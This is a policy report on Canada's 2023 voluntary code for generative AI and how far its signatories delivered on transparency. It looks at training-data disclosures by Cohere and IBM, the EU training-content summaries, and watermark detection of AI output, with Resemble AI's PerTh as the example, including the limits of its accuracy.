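# Canada's voluntary generative AI code: what signatories promised on transparency, detection and AI disclosure, and what they delivered

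## What the code asks, and of whom

Canada's voluntary code of conduct for advanced generative AI lists measures for organisations that build or run generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound, video or computer code on request. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal industry department, drafted the code in the summer of 2023, and its then minister, François-Philippe Champagne, launched it in Montréal on September 27. ISED lists 46 signatories, including IBM, the bank CIBC, several research institutes and Cohere, a Toronto company that builds language models.

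ISED grouped the measures under six principles. One is transparency, and the others are safety, accountability, validity and robustness, fairness and equity, and human oversight and monitoring. The four transparency measures are to publish what the system can and cannot do, describe its training data, offer a free way to detect what it generates, and make sure that nobody mistakes it for a human. Which of these apply to a signatory, if any, depends on its role and on who can use its system.

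### Why ISED wrote it

ISED's *Question Period Note* (2024), a briefing for the minister, identifies OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 as the start of the international concern that led to the code. Other governments were already responding. In testimony posted on openparliament.ca, a government witness told a parliamentary committee that G7 leaders at Hiroshima had asked their digital ministers to work on principles for generative AI and possibly a code of conduct, and that the Biden administration had obtained commitments from the largest American developers. Canada wanted to contribute to the G7 work and to have guardrails at home.

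The government also had a bill in progress, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), which it had introduced in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27. AIDA would have set requirements for people who develop or deploy "high-impact systems", but it left ISED to define both the systems and the measures in later regulations (Hemmadi, 2023, *Cohere, Coveo, Ada sign on to Ottawa’s voluntary code for generative AI*). The House of Commons industry committee began its review only the day before the code's launch. In its *Frequently asked questions for the Voluntary Code of Conduct*, ISED said it did not expect the act to receive royal assent before 2024. The regulations would have come later still. The launch announcement, *Minister Champagne launches voluntary code of conduct* (Government of Canada, 2023), therefore described the code as a "critical bridge" until AIDA came into force.

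The code was drafted quickly and launched twelve days after the last consultation roundtable. ISED's *What We Heard*, the department's summary of the consultation, lists seven roundtables between August 10 and September 15 and 24 written submissions, with 92 groups and individuals taking part in all. Some respondents doubted that firms would follow a voluntary code, and several asked what role it would play once AIDA was in force.

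AIDA died in January 2025, when the prorogation of Parliament ended the session, according to an unofficial chronology in the AI Governance Tracker's *Minister Champagne launches Voluntary Code of Conduct for Advanced Generative AI*. In *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, the law professor Teresa Scassa wrote that the lack of consultation on the bill should have taught ISED how much the public wants to be heard on AI. The code stayed in place after the bill died, but its text changed slightly. In a November 2, 2023 printout of the web page, ISED's *Voluntary Code of Conduct on the Responsible Development and Management* (2023), firms are to apply the measures "in advance of binding regulation" under AIDA. The June 2026 copy no longer has those words.

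### Whom each measure binds

ISED (2023) set out all the measures in one table, sorted by an organisation's role and by how widely its system is available. Two footnotes to the 2023 version define the roles. Developing a system includes "methodology selection, collection and processing of datasets, model building, and testing". Managing its operations includes putting it into operation, controlling its parameters and access to it, and monitoring it. More recent federal papers use "deployer" for roughly the same role as "manager". A company that trains a model and also hosts it for customers is both a developer and a manager.

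| Transparency measure | Developers, all advanced generative systems | Managers, all advanced generative systems | Developers, systems available for public use | Managers, systems available for public use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish information on the system's capabilities and limitations | No | No | Yes | No |
| Publish a description of the types of training data, and of the steps taken to identify and mitigate risks | No | No | Yes | No |
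| Develop and implement a reliable, freely available method to detect the system's output, starting with audio-visual content | No | No | Yes | No |
| Clearly and prominently identify as AI any system that people could mistake for a human | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The duties to publish and to provide detection therefore apply only to developers, and only when their systems are available for public use. A developer that serves a closed group of clients has a duty under the safety principle to give them guidance on appropriate use, but no duty to publish anything or provide a detection tool. The manager is responsible for identifying the system as AI, whoever built it and however few people use it.

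A developer's transparency commitments thus depend on whether its system is "available for public use", a phrase ISED did not define. The nearest thing to a definition is a passage in the preamble about systems "made widely available for use", which are open to a wider range of misuse. The code sets no minimum number of users and has no rule for a system sold to any business that wants it. During the consultation, some stakeholders told ISED that ChatGPT and a tool for a company's own staff carry different risks, and that the code should leave out the second kind. ISED kept such systems in the code but exempted their developers from all four transparency measures.

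The meaning of public use matters most for Cohere. It is a developer on any reading of the code, and Hemmadi described its language models as built for business applications. If selling to businesses keeps a model out of public use, none of the three developer measures apply to that model. If anyone can open an account or download the model, all three very probably apply. ISED gave Llama, a family of models that Meta offers for download, as an example of a system that should be subject to the code, which suggests that the department had more in mind than consumer chatbots. However, the example concerns the scope of the code as a whole and does not settle where public use begins.

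Ada sells customer-service chatbots. The code's preamble describes customer service tools as adaptations of generative systems that carry a narrower range of risks but still need safeguards. This suggests that they fall outside ISED's exclusion for generative tools that perform specific, low-risk functions, such as correcting grammar. Where Ada operates such a bot, it is a manager, and the duty to identify the bot as AI applies to it. Whether it is also a developer depends on how much of the underlying system it builds. The retailer or airline that puts the bot on its own website is arguably a manager too, and may never have signed the code.

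CNIB is a charity for people who are blind or have low vision. The three developer measures apply to it only if it builds a generative system for the public, and the fourth applies only if it runs a chatbot or voice agent that a caller could mistake for a person. A signatory that does neither can publish nothing about AI and still comply fully with the transparency principle. This means that many signatories' silence on transparency is not evidence of failure.

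### Who signed

The list of signatories grew in five steps. It had fourteen organisations by autumn 2023. Four Government of Canada news releases cover the additions: *More organizations sign on to Canada’s voluntary AI code of conduct* (2023), *Eight organizations to join Canada's voluntary AI code of conduct* (2024), *Even more organizations adopting Canada’s voluntary code of conduct on artificial intelligence* (2024) and *Canada moves toward safe and responsible artificial intelligence* (2025).

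| Joined | Signatories | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| September–October 2023 | Ada, AlayaCare, Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii), Appen, BlackBerry, Cohere, Council of Canadian Innovators, Coveo, Mila, OpenText, Ranovus, Responsible Artificial Intelligence Institute, TELUS, Vector Institute | 14 |
| December 7, 2023 | AltaML, BlueDot, CGI, IBM, kama.ai, Protexxa, Resemble AI, Scale AI | 22 |
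| May 27, 2024 | Mastercard, Salesforce, Lenovo, Kyndryl, Levio, Alloprof, MaRS Discovery District, OACIQ (the self-regulatory body for Québec real estate brokers) | 30 |
| November 8, 2024 | CNIB, Dayforce Canada, Dimonoff, Geotab, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Interac, Nuvei, SAP Canada, TELUS Digital, Workday | 40 |
| March 6, 2025 | CIBC, Clir, Cofomo, Intel, Jolera, PaymentEvolution | 46 |

The list seems to have stopped growing at 46 signatories. ISED's *Appearance before the Standing Committee on Science and Research* (2025), a binder officials prepared for the minister's appearance on December 3, 2025, still lists 46, as does the copy of ISED's page from June 10, 2026. The AI Governance Tracker lists 51 for March 2025, but the government's own release from that month has 46, and the department's list is more reliable.

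The "Scale AI" on ISED's list of signatories is almost certainly the Canadian organisation, not the American data-labelling company of the same name, though the list doesn't describe it. The OECD's *Scale AI (Canada)* describes the Canadian organisation as a public–private partnership in Montréal that promotes AI in supply chains, with support from ISED. ISED counts it among the country's Global Innovation Clusters. It also organised the conference where Champagne launched the code, according to IT World Canada's *Responsible AI headlines at ALL IN*.

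The signatories include payment companies, a regulator of Québec real estate brokers, a lobby group for technology firms and a homework-help service, and fewer companies whose business is building general-purpose models. ISED named ChatGPT, Midjourney, Bard and Llama to show what the code was for, but none of the companies that make them (OpenAI, Midjourney, Google and Meta) has signed. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft took part in the 2023 consultation but have not signed either. Hemmadi noted that by the day of the Canadian launch, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had all given voluntary commitments to the White House. Cohere had signed up to both those commitments and the Canadian code. ISED wrote the developer measures with mass-market systems in mind, but the companies behind the best-known of those systems have not committed to them.

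### What a signature is worth

The code's wording is fairly strong. ISED wrote that "signatories to this code commit to adopting the identified measures", and the heading of the table that follows describes the measures as "to be undertaken". But the launch release referred only to measures that organisations "are encouraged to apply", and Hemmadi reported the commitments as non-binding from the first day.

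ISED set no deadline for signatories to put measures in place and did not require them to report progress. It also provided for no compliance checks or penalties. The code does mention third-party audits, but only of systems before their release, and developers of public systems are to arrange these themselves. Developers are also to keep a database of incidents, but they do not have to show it to the department.

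By 2026 the department's language had softened further. In its discussion paper that July, *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency*, ISED writes that the code "provides guidance" and "outlines best practices", and it calls the detection measure "a recommendation". In discussing incident databases, it describes the code more bluntly as "voluntary and not enforceable". However, ISED still writes that signatories "commit" to identifying chatbots that people might mistake for humans. A company that read only the 2026 paper could reasonably think of the detection tool as advice, although the code itself does not support that reading.

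The same paper surveys how the market handles each transparency problem and cites no review of what signatories have done. When officials have offered evidence that the code works, they have cited the number of signatories. In the 2024 note for Question Period, they called its steady growth "a testament" to Canadian firms' commitment to responsible AI. The number shows that firms are willing to sign, but not whether any of them published a description of training data.

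### The dispute over its worth

The best-known refusal came on launch day from Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify. He tweeted that the code was a case of "EFRAID", an acronym for an imagined "existential fatalistic risk from AI delusion disease", and added "I won't support it." He objected to regulation as such, arguing that Canada does not need more "referees" and needs to encourage people to build companies. Shopify had already launched an AI assistant for merchants, to which the code might have applied.

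Mark Doble, who runs Alexi, a Toronto maker of AI tools for lawyers, read the code's details and found "nothing really meaningful or additive to what already exists". He told the Canadian Press, in a September 2024 report carried by CKOM, that employment, human rights, privacy and competition law already cover most of the harms AI could cause. He called the code both "performative" and "overreach", which is hard to reconcile, because a code that adds nothing can hardly overreach. The first criticism is also weak when applied to the code's written transparency commitments. ISED confirmed in 2026 that Canadian law does not currently require developers or deployers to disclose AI-generated content, so a signatory that supplied a free detection tool would be doing more than any general Canadian rule requires.

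Critics on the other side thought the code lacked substance. In an open letter published two days before the launch, 45 organisations and academics compared it to "a statement of principles" and complained that its fairness assessment left out privacy and questionable data practices.

The code's defenders answered in the same CKOM report. Audrey Champoux, the minister's spokesperson, called the code "an important first step" towards responsible development and said that more companies were interested in signing. Kosta Starostin, Cohere's director of legal, said that it had "crystalized" the way forward when no one knew what governments would want, and gave firms a framework to rely on until AIDA arrived. AIDA collapsed the following January, which removed part of that benefit. Starostin also wished that more Canadian companies would join. Diane Gutiw of the consulting firm CGI found a lot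 of overlap between the code and CGI's existing principles, which made signing comfortable. Gutiw meant this as praise, but it is close to Doble's complaint, because a firm already doing these things had little to change.

Salesforce gave the only concrete example of a change in behaviour. The company had always used adversarial testing, in which staff simulate attacks on a system to find its weaknesses. Paula Goldman, its chief ethical and humane use officer, said that signing had encouraged it to do more, but she gave no figures. The example falls under the code's principle of validity and robustness rather than transparency. None of the signatories in the report pointed to a document, a detection tool or a notice to users that exists because of the code.

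### Where the code stands now

The government has not replaced AIDA with another general AI law. On June 4, 2026 it launched a national strategy, *AI for All*, which contains no plan for AI-specific regulation. The strategy relies on privacy and online safety legislation and adds a voluntary certification programme. In *AI for All, Details to Follow*, the University of Ottawa law professor Michael Geist criticised it the same day for putting off the hard choices. He regarded its commitment on transparency as little more than a promise to keep working. He accepted the decision not to copy the European Union's AI Act but found the lack of clear transparency requirements "harder to understand".

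The Government of Canada (2026) began the promised work with a public consultation that ran from July 23 to September 23. Three of its five topics revisit the code's transparency principle: detecting AI-generated content, knowing when one is dealing with an AI system, and getting usable information about how systems are made and what they can do. The fourth, serious incidents, overlaps with the code's measure on incident databases, and the fifth is AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. For each topic, ISED asked whether existing practice is good enough and, if not, which instrument should fill the gap. The options included regulation and codes of conduct. Geist (2026), in *An AI Transparency Act for Canada*, argued for a statute that would require companies to disclose their safety and escalation policies and the works in their training data, and to report each year on government demands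 for user data.

On its consultation page, *Have your say on advancing AI transparency in Canada* (2026), ISED promised to review the submissions and publish a What We Heard report. A search in early December 2026 found no such report. For now, the code remains in place on its 2023 terms, and any organisation can sign it.

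## Publishing what systems can do and what they were trained on

Two of the code's transparency measures call for documents from developers of public systems. One document covers what the system can and cannot do, and the other covers the "types" of training data and how the developer identified and mitigated risks. Developers usually put this information in a model card, which describes what a model does, where it fails and how people should use it.

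Very little text would satisfy either measure. ISED (2023) prescribed no format, level of detail or schedule for updates. A developer could describe the types of its training data as "web pages, computer code and licensed images" without naming any website or dataset. A few sentences on the model's strengths and weaknesses, and on how the developer identified and reduced risks, would arguably cover the rest. The code's stated aim for transparency is that consumers can make informed decisions and experts can "evaluate whether risks have been adequately addressed". Experts could not do that from a list of data types, so a company can carry out both measures and still fall well short of the aim.

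### From provenance to types

The first draft, the Government of Canada's *Canadian Guardrails for Generative AI* (2023), asked for more. ISED put it out for comment that August. It would have had developers and deployers "provide a meaningful explanation of the process used to develop the system", including where the training data came from and how risks were handled. It mentioned capabilities and limitations only under safety, as an example of what firms could make clear to users to keep them from, say, relying on a language model for legal advice.

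In the final code, ISED dropped the explanation of the development process and replaced the "provenance" of training data with its "types". It also made the example about capabilities and limitations a separate measure, and limited both duties to developers of public systems. *Uncovering gaps in Canada’s Voluntary Code of Conduct for generative AI*, Baldridge and Sandhu's comparison of the draft and final codes for the Schwartz Reisman Institute at the University of Toronto, lists the loss of "meaningful explainability" among the most significant changes. That label is slightly loose, since the draft asked how a company had built its system, not why the system gave a particular answer. The switch from provenance to types, which their list omits, probably matters more. A photographer who knows where a developer got its images can work out whether hers are likely to be among them, but she can't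 if she knows only that the developer used images.

Participants in the consultation had disagreed about how much developers should disclose. Some told ISED that academics and other third parties could better identify risks to the public if developers disclosed their datasets and training methods, and they wanted a limited group of vetted researchers to see details of a system's design. Others feared that such disclosure would give away intellectual property or expose them to litigation. Another suggestion was to publish only what users and downstream firms need to use a system safely. Cohere, IBM and organisations of performers and songwriters took part, but ISED did not record who held which view. The code's final wording is closest to the suggestion to publish only what safe use requires, and it gives researchers no special access.

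Baldridge and Sandhu also criticised the code for ignoring copyrighted material in training data, which they thought could lead to disputes like those already under way in other countries. They wanted standards for data quality and regular reporting to government on datasets. Some participants in the consultation had argued against extending the code to copyright because the Copyright Act already covers it. This is a weak argument against disclosure, because a writer who cannot find out whether a developer used her book has little chance to invoke the Act. ISED nearly conceded this in its 2026 discussion paper, where it wrote that rightsholders want this information for licensing and possible enforcement. It also asked how much detail is feasible at the scale of training data, and how to protect commercially sensitive information.

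### Cohere

Cohere's newest general-purpose model is Command A+, released on May 20, 2026. The models Cohere has announced since do narrower jobs such as coding, translation, transcription and search. Anyone can download Command A+ under an open licence or try it for free, so it very likely counts as available for public use.

Cohere describes its model's capabilities reasonably well in its online documentation. The model takes in text and images, produces text in 48 languages, and can carry out multi-step tasks by using other software. The same page has no section on limitations. It lists technical limits, such as how much text the model can handle at once, and a knowledge cutoff of April 1, 2025. It does not cover what kinds of mistakes the model makes, which languages it handles less well or which tasks it should not be used for, although Cohere does refer customers to a usage policy.

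The paragraph on training data is better. Cohere lists publicly available text and images, datasets from specialist vendors, and its own datasets, some of them synthetic (generated by software). It may also use de-identified customer inputs in limited circumstances, where the customer's settings and Cohere's terms allow. Because this describes the types of data used, it meets the measure on a plain reading. On risks, Cohere mentions filtering out toxic or harmful content and lists "safety modes" among the model's features, but it reports no safety test results on the page.

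A link at the bottom leads to a longer document, Cohere's *Public Summary of Training Content for Command A+* (2026), which follows a European Union template. It contains Cohere's most specific statement about the data, that it "includes text from Common Crawl", a large public archive of web pages. The template also calls for the most relevant domain names, but Cohere names none and writes that they include "publicly available content in a variety of media types and languages", which describes most of the internet.

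Some of the other answers are more useful. Cohere says that it generated synthetic data with its earlier model Command A and with internal models, and that it no longer uses the crawler that collected web data for it before August 2025. Its policy requires crawlers to respect robots.txt, the file where a website's owner lists what crawlers should not access. It also belongs to the Internet Watch Foundation, which works to remove child sexual abuse material. Cohere says data collection ended in April 2026, a year after the knowledge cut-off in its documentation. Both dates could be right if the later data taught the model skills rather than facts, but Cohere doesn't explain the gap in either place.

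Cohere had published much less about its data in earlier years. In *Please document pretraining datasets*, a comment on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, markding complained that the data statement on Cohere's website seemed to apply to models several years old and gave no details even about those. The comment was about Command R+, a sibling of Command R. Cohere had released Command R in March 2024, about six months after it signed the code. For Command R, the European Open Source AI Index found no documentation, listing or audit of the data used in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Cohere identified that data only as "coheretext-filtered". This file label does not describe the types of data used, so we found no evidence that Cohere delivered on this point for its first major release after signing.

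Between 2024 and 2026, Cohere's main documentation improved on data but became thinner on limitations. The *Command R and Command R+ Model Card* (2024) reports results on BOLD, a set of nearly 24,000 prompts that test for bias by profession, gender, race, religion and political ideology. It concludes that both models "show a lack of bias", which is generous for a single benchmark. It also sets out intended and prohibited uses, and has sections on toxicity, languages the models handle less well, and potential misuse. Of these topics, the page for Command A+ covers only intended uses.

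### IBM

IBM released the Granite 4.2 language models on August 25, 2026, in three sizes, all free to download. *Granite-4.2-8B*, the model card for the middle size, is fairly detailed. It lists the model's capabilities and its scores on twenty benchmarks, some of them poor. The model completed about a fifth of the tasks in Terminal-Bench, which tests working through a computer's command line.

The card also has a limitations section, where IBM warns that performance may vary in languages other than English and that the model may "occasionally produce inaccurate, biased, or unsafe responses". IBM recommends running a second model, Granite Guardian, alongside it to catch risky content. Much of this is true of any language model, but it meets the measure and is more than Cohere offers for Command A+.

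IBM lists four sources of data for fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to follow instructions: public datasets with permissive licences, synthetic data, records of AI agents at work, and "a curated selection of human-authored data". The last is IBM's vaguest statement about its data, since it could cover almost anything written by a person.

For pre-training, IBM refers readers to its account of the previous generation of models, on which it built the new ones. IBM's *Granite 4.1 LLMs* gives the data mixture for each phase, covering about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in total. The first and largest phase was about 59% web pages from Common Crawl, 20% computer code, 10.5% technical documents and 7% mathematics, with small shares of other languages and specialist material. In the second phase, IBM raised mathematics to 35% and code to 30%. It also published scores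 on three safety benchmarks. This is far more detail than the code calls for.

The names of the datasets are harder to find. IBM writes in the card that a full listing "is available" in an online repository. Kili Technology's *Data Story* reports that on September 9, two weeks after the release, the repository folder held only a notice that the files were in preparation. Kili sells data services, so it is not a neutral reviewer, and IBM may have added the files since.

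IBM disclosed far more about an older model, Granite 3.3, in a report it wrote for a transparency index. IBM names its five largest public sources, including the web collections FineWeb and DCLM-Baseline, and its commercial suppliers: "We license data from OntoChem IT Solutions, Webhose, IEEE, and Scale." Neither company says anything else this specific about its data. IBM estimates that 80% of the non-code documents were in English and that 40% of the material it acquired concerned finance and business. It also describes eight processing steps, one of which removes pages from sites known to share pirated or harmful content.

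IBM seems to have started disclosing its training data before it signed the code in December 2023, not in response to it. According to Red Hat, an IBM subsidiary, IBM disclosed the specific datasets behind granite.13b.v1, the original Granite model, which also dates from 2023. The dates are too close together to prove whether the disclosure or the signing came first.

### An outside measurement

The report on Granite 3.3 was IBM's submission to the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford-led project that scores developers on how much they disclose. The index has 100 indicators, each worth one point, covering the resources that went into a model, the model itself, and its distribution and use. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) includes 20 indicators on data alone, covering how a company acquired and processed its data and what the data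 contained.

| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Top score | Signatories of the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Cohere (near the average) |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | IBM |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | IBM (95) |

IBM's score of 95 is the highest in the index's history. It earned six of those points by disclosing things no other company did. xAI and Midjourney scored lowest in 2025, with 14 each. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about, as it had been in 2023, when Cohere was among the companies scored.

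The index is of limited use for assessing the code because it has covered only two of the 46 signatories. It has never covered both in the same edition, so it cannot rank them against each other. The researchers also rewrote the indicators for 2025, so comparisons between years are rough.

IBM's score also needs careful interpretation. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists IBM among seven companies that submitted their own reports, and Wan and colleagues found that such companies score considerably higher. IBM got some of its points for stating that it used no customer data and commissioned no new human-written data, and for explaining that its contract with Webhose forbids it to discuss payment. These facts are useful but easy to disclose. The score is also only for Granite 3.3. Nobody has scored Granite 4.2, for which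 the list of datasets was still missing in September.

### The European summary

Since August 2, 2025, the EU's AI Act has required every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the summary's form. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) explains that the duty is meant to help people exercise their rights, especially over copyright and personal data. Canada's draft had suggested similar disclosure by referring to provenance.

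Blankvoort and Pandit work at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, which collects the summaries and grades each from A+ to F on transparency and on usefulness. Blankvoort and colleagues base the transparency grade on how clear, structured, accurate and consistent a summary is, and the usefulness grade on whether the people affected can understand the training and act on what they read.

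*GPAI Training Transparency*, a running list by the AI Accountability Lab, gives Cohere's training-data summary for Command A+ a C for transparency and a C for usefulness. Those grades are ordinary, as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a C+ and a D+, and Anthropic's recent Claude models mostly have a C and a D+. But Cohere could have published a better summary. Aleph Alpha, a German developer that The Decoder reported Cohere had recently acquired, has an A+ for transparency and a C+ for usefulness.

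The lab found no summary for IBM's Granite 4.0, 4.1 or 4.2, or for three of Cohere's smaller models. It calls its list of missing summaries preliminary, and summaries it did not find may still exist. It is still odd that no one seems to have found the IBM summaries, since European law requires them and IBM has told the public more about its training data than any other company in the index.

### Why they published

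Cohere fairly clearly published its most detailed disclosure, the training data summary for Command A+, because of the EU AI Act. The first version is dated July 31, 2026, ten weeks after the model's release and two days before the EU began enforcing the duty to publish one. It lists Cohere Germany as the provider and gives "AI Act Request" as the subject line for questions. Its mention of Common Crawl therefore cannot count as delivery on the Canadian code. The paragraph on data types in Cohere's ordinary documentation can count, though EU rules plausibly influenced that too, since the page has a line for the EU summary and repeats some of its headings.

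Customer demand is the more likely explanation for IBM's openness. The top three companies in the 2025 index all sell mainly to businesses, and ISED observed in 2026 that organisations increasingly seek detailed documentation before they adopt another organisation's model. IBM treats openness as a selling point. When it launched Granite 4.0, it advertised an international certificate for responsible AI management, obtained after a months-long outside audit in which the auditors had access to the training data.

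Customer demand cannot fully explain the difference, because Cohere also sells to businesses. Cohere (2026) promotes Command A+ to governments and regulated industries for its "transparency, control, and efficiency", yet in 2024 it told buyers of Command R almost nothing about the training data. Wan and colleagues concluded that disclosure mostly reflects how much priority a company gives it, and the contrast between these two firms is consistent with this.

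Cohere's 2024 model card, which gives bias results and lists uses to avoid, is the best candidate for an effect of the code. But Cohere's *Submission to the Committee for Study of AIDA* (2024) notes that the company had also signed the White House commitments and endorsed the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, and any of the three could have prompted the card. In the same brief, Cohere argued that the business deploying a model is better placed than its developer to meet transparency requirements, because the right level of detail depends on how people will use the system. That position is reasonable but awkward for Cohere, which had signed a code that places both publication duties on developers. Neither Cohere's two documents on Command A+ nor IBM's card for Granite 4.2 mentions the Canadian code.

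ISED itself seems to expect little from the code's measure on training data. In its 2026 paper, it described transparency about training data as "far less developed" than other documentation and said detailed disclosure of datasets was rare. In its list of existing Canadian initiatives on information about AI systems, it cited the code only for the measure on capabilities and limitations. Its example of a rule on training data came from the EU.

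## A free way to detect generated content

Besides documents, ISED asked developers of public systems for a "reliable and freely available" way to recognise content their own systems have produced, starting with audio and video. It suggested watermarking as one option.

That wording leaves room for argument. ISED set no error rate for "reliable". "Freely available" most naturally means that anyone can check a file without paying, though a developer could argue that free code is enough, even if only a programmer can run it. The method needs to recognise only the developer's own output, so a voice company does not have to detect audio from a rival's model. Makers of text models have a reason to act later because the near-term focus is on audio and video, but they are not exempt, and the code is now three years old.

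In practice, the most important limit is that a developer's detector covers only that developer's own output. In its 2026 discussion paper, ISED described an Ottawa couple who lost a significant sum in 2023 after a deepfake video of a well-known person persuaded them to invest. A developer's detector could have helped them only if the fraudster had used that developer's system and the couple had known which detector to try. A negative result would have been weak evidence that the video was real, because it could still have come from another system or lost its mark before it reached them.

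### Three techniques

A watermark is a hidden signal in the content itself, such as slight changes to an image's pixels, that a matching tool can find. Provenance metadata is stored in the file alongside the content and can record where the content came from, who changed it and whether AI was involved. Its main technical specification comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. A classifier is software trained on examples that examines a finished file and estimates how likely it is that AI made it, whichever system produced it.

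Metadata can carry the most detail but is the easiest to lose, since many programs drop it when they convert or upload a file. A watermark survives more handling, but it is present only if the developer added it. A classifier needs no help from the developer, so it is the only one of the three that is much use against a fraudster. But it gives a probability rather than a statement of origin, and it has to be updated as new generators appear.

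ISED considers marking comparatively well developed for images, audio and video, but wrote that text watermarks "remain brittle and easy to remove". Many experts do not think text watermarks are mature enough to rely on. Text has less room to hide a signal. In one method, a model rewrites a passage with slightly different words and sentence structures, and the pattern of those choices is the watermark, which ordinary editing can disturb.

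Many companies have not adopted the techniques, even for the media where they are better developed. Meade (2026), in *PerTh Multimodal*, cites 2025 research in which only 38% of AI generators had adequate watermarking. Meade is director of machine learning at Resemble AI, which sells watermarks, so he has a commercial interest in the gap. He also cites tests from the Interspeech 2025 conference in which newer forms of audio compression badly damaged watermarks, even when the systems had been trained to survive compression.

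### How a watermark works

Resemble AI, a synthetic voice company, signed the code in December 2023. Its audio watermark, PerTh, uses two neural networks, an encoder that inserts the mark and a decoder that reads it.

The encoder works on a spectrogram, a map of how loud each frequency is at each moment. A loud sound hides quieter sounds close to it in pitch and time, so a listener will not notice small changes in some parts of the map. The encoder adds a faint pattern in those parts, and the system turns the map back into sound. The decoder can later check a copy of the clip for the pattern. The simpler version of PerTh reports only whether a mark is present, while the other recovers a message of 16 bits (ones and zeros), which could, for example, identify a customer.

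During training, the engineers add noise to the marked audio or compress it before the decoder receives it, so the decoder learns to find the mark in clips that people have edited or re-encoded.

Some bits still come out wrong, so the developer has to decide how many must match before the decoder reports a watermark. A lower threshold catches more real watermarks but also reports them in more clips that have none (false positives). Meade recommends a default of 13 matching bits out of 16, which finds 99.9% of watermarks and gives a false positive for about 1% of random bit strings.

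### Why an accurate detector can mislead

How far a positive result can be trusted depends on both those rates and how common marked clips are. Suppose a newsroom checks 10,000 voice clips, of which 100 carry one company's watermark and 9,900 do not. The table applies Meade's error rates to these clips.

| Bits that must match | Marked clips found (of 100) | False alarms (of 9,900) | Share of positive results that are correct |
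|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | about 100 | about 99 | about 50% |
| 14 | about 99 | about 20 | about 83% |
| 15 | about 92 | about 3 | about 97% |

At the default threshold, half of the positive results are wrong, although the detector misses almost nothing. If half of the 10,000 clips carried the mark, about 99% of the positive results would be correct at the same threshold. Meade sensibly recommends 14 bits where a false positive could have legal consequences, but about one positive result in six would still be wrong in this newsroom.

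The error rates are also for ideal conditions. They match a calculation that assumes each bit survives 97% of the time, independently of the others. Meade warns that fewer than 80% of the bits in the 16-bit version may survive some kinds of processing. At 80%, the same calculation gives a detection rate of about 60% at the default threshold. He writes that the simpler version, which only reports whether a mark is present, does not have this weakness.

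A detector can therefore be "reliable" in the sense that it rarely misses a mark and still be a poor basis for accusing anyone, because it may also flag unmarked content. ISED did not say which kind of error matters more or require developers to publish either error rate.

### Resemble AI

Resemble AI marks its output by default, but possibly not all of it. On its product page, *PerTh Watermarker*, the company says the mark is in "every clip Resemble creates", but also that customers who need explicit control can configure watermarking "per request". It does not say whether they can turn it off. Its free voice model, Chatterbox, also marks every output by default, but the people who run it control its open-source code, so Resemble cannot guarantee that they leave the mark in.

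Resemble stopped selling voice generation to new customers in August 2026 to concentrate on detecting deepfakes. Its chief executive announced the change in *Why a former voice AI company went all in on deepfake detection* (Ahmed, 2026). According to *Resemble AI 2026*, a review by Voiceflow, which sells voice agents, Resemble still supports existing customers and Chatterbox remains free to use. Because Chatterbox is a generative system available to the public, the detection measure still applies to Resemble.

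Members of the public have several ways to check a file with Resemble's tools.

| Tool | What it looks for | Media | Cost and access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original PerTh software | Resemble's first watermark | Audio | Free, but the user has to run code |
| Online watermark check | Both versions of Resemble's watermark, and Google's SynthID | Audio, images, video | $0.0002 per check, with an account |
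| WhatsApp service | Signs of AI from any source | Audio, images, video | Free |
| Bot on X | Signs of AI from any source | Images, video | Free, by replying to a post |
| Browser extension | Signs of AI from any source | Audio, images, video | Four free scans a day, with a free account |

The free software comes closest to what ISED described, since it detects Resemble's own mark at no cost. PyPI lists the package, *resemble-perth*, under an open-source licence. But most people who receive a suspicious voice message cannot run a Python package. The software may also miss newer marks. Resemble AI states in its technical documentation, *Watermarking*, that its watermarking service now applies the second version of PerTh, while the free software is the original.

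The online check covers both versions. Resemble AI lists a price of one dollar for 5,000 checks, so cost is hardly an obstacle. The setup is more of one, because the user needs an access token and must first put the file at a public web address (Resemble AI's *Detect Watermark*). The company also writes in *Resemble DETECT* that anyone with a free account can run its tools on their own files without a credit card. This free use may include some watermark checks.

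Speechify, a voice company that has not signed the code, announced a simpler arrangement in August 2026: a watermark check that needs no credentials and gives a yes-or-no answer, according to Speechify's *API* (2026).

For most people, the WhatsApp service is easier to use than any of Resemble's watermark checks. Resemble AI's *Democratizing Truth* (2025) announced that anyone could send suspicious media to the service and get an immediate analysis. The company added an X bot in January 2026, described in its *We Built a Deepfake Detection Bot for X* (2026). Both are classifiers. The code does not rule them out, since it gives watermarking only as an example, and a classifier that recognises synthetic voices in general should recognise Resemble's too. But a classifier cannot show that a clip came from Resemble.

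There is little independent evidence on how well the tools work. Resemble AI's *Resemble Watermarker* gives a decoding accuracy of 99.9% for the original PerTh, while another of the company's product pages gives about 95%. The newer version's score of over 99% comes from internal testing. Meade acknowledges that four common kinds of audio processing weakened the original, and that nobody has yet tested the new version on anything but speech.

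The only outside comparison of the watermark is Wizwand's *Watermark Detection on Clotho 1.0 (test)*, a May 2026 table on a website that collects benchmark results. PerTh scored 99 or 100 out of 100 after several ordinary edits, including MP3 compression, but below 40 against attacks that adapt to the watermark. The table has rival watermarks' scores for only one of those attacks, and they did no better on it. Clotho is a collection of everyday sounds, not speech, so the test may be unfair to a speech watermark. The table also came out a month before Meade's article on the new version. These results suggest that PerTh probably survives ordinary editing but not a determined attempt to defeat it.

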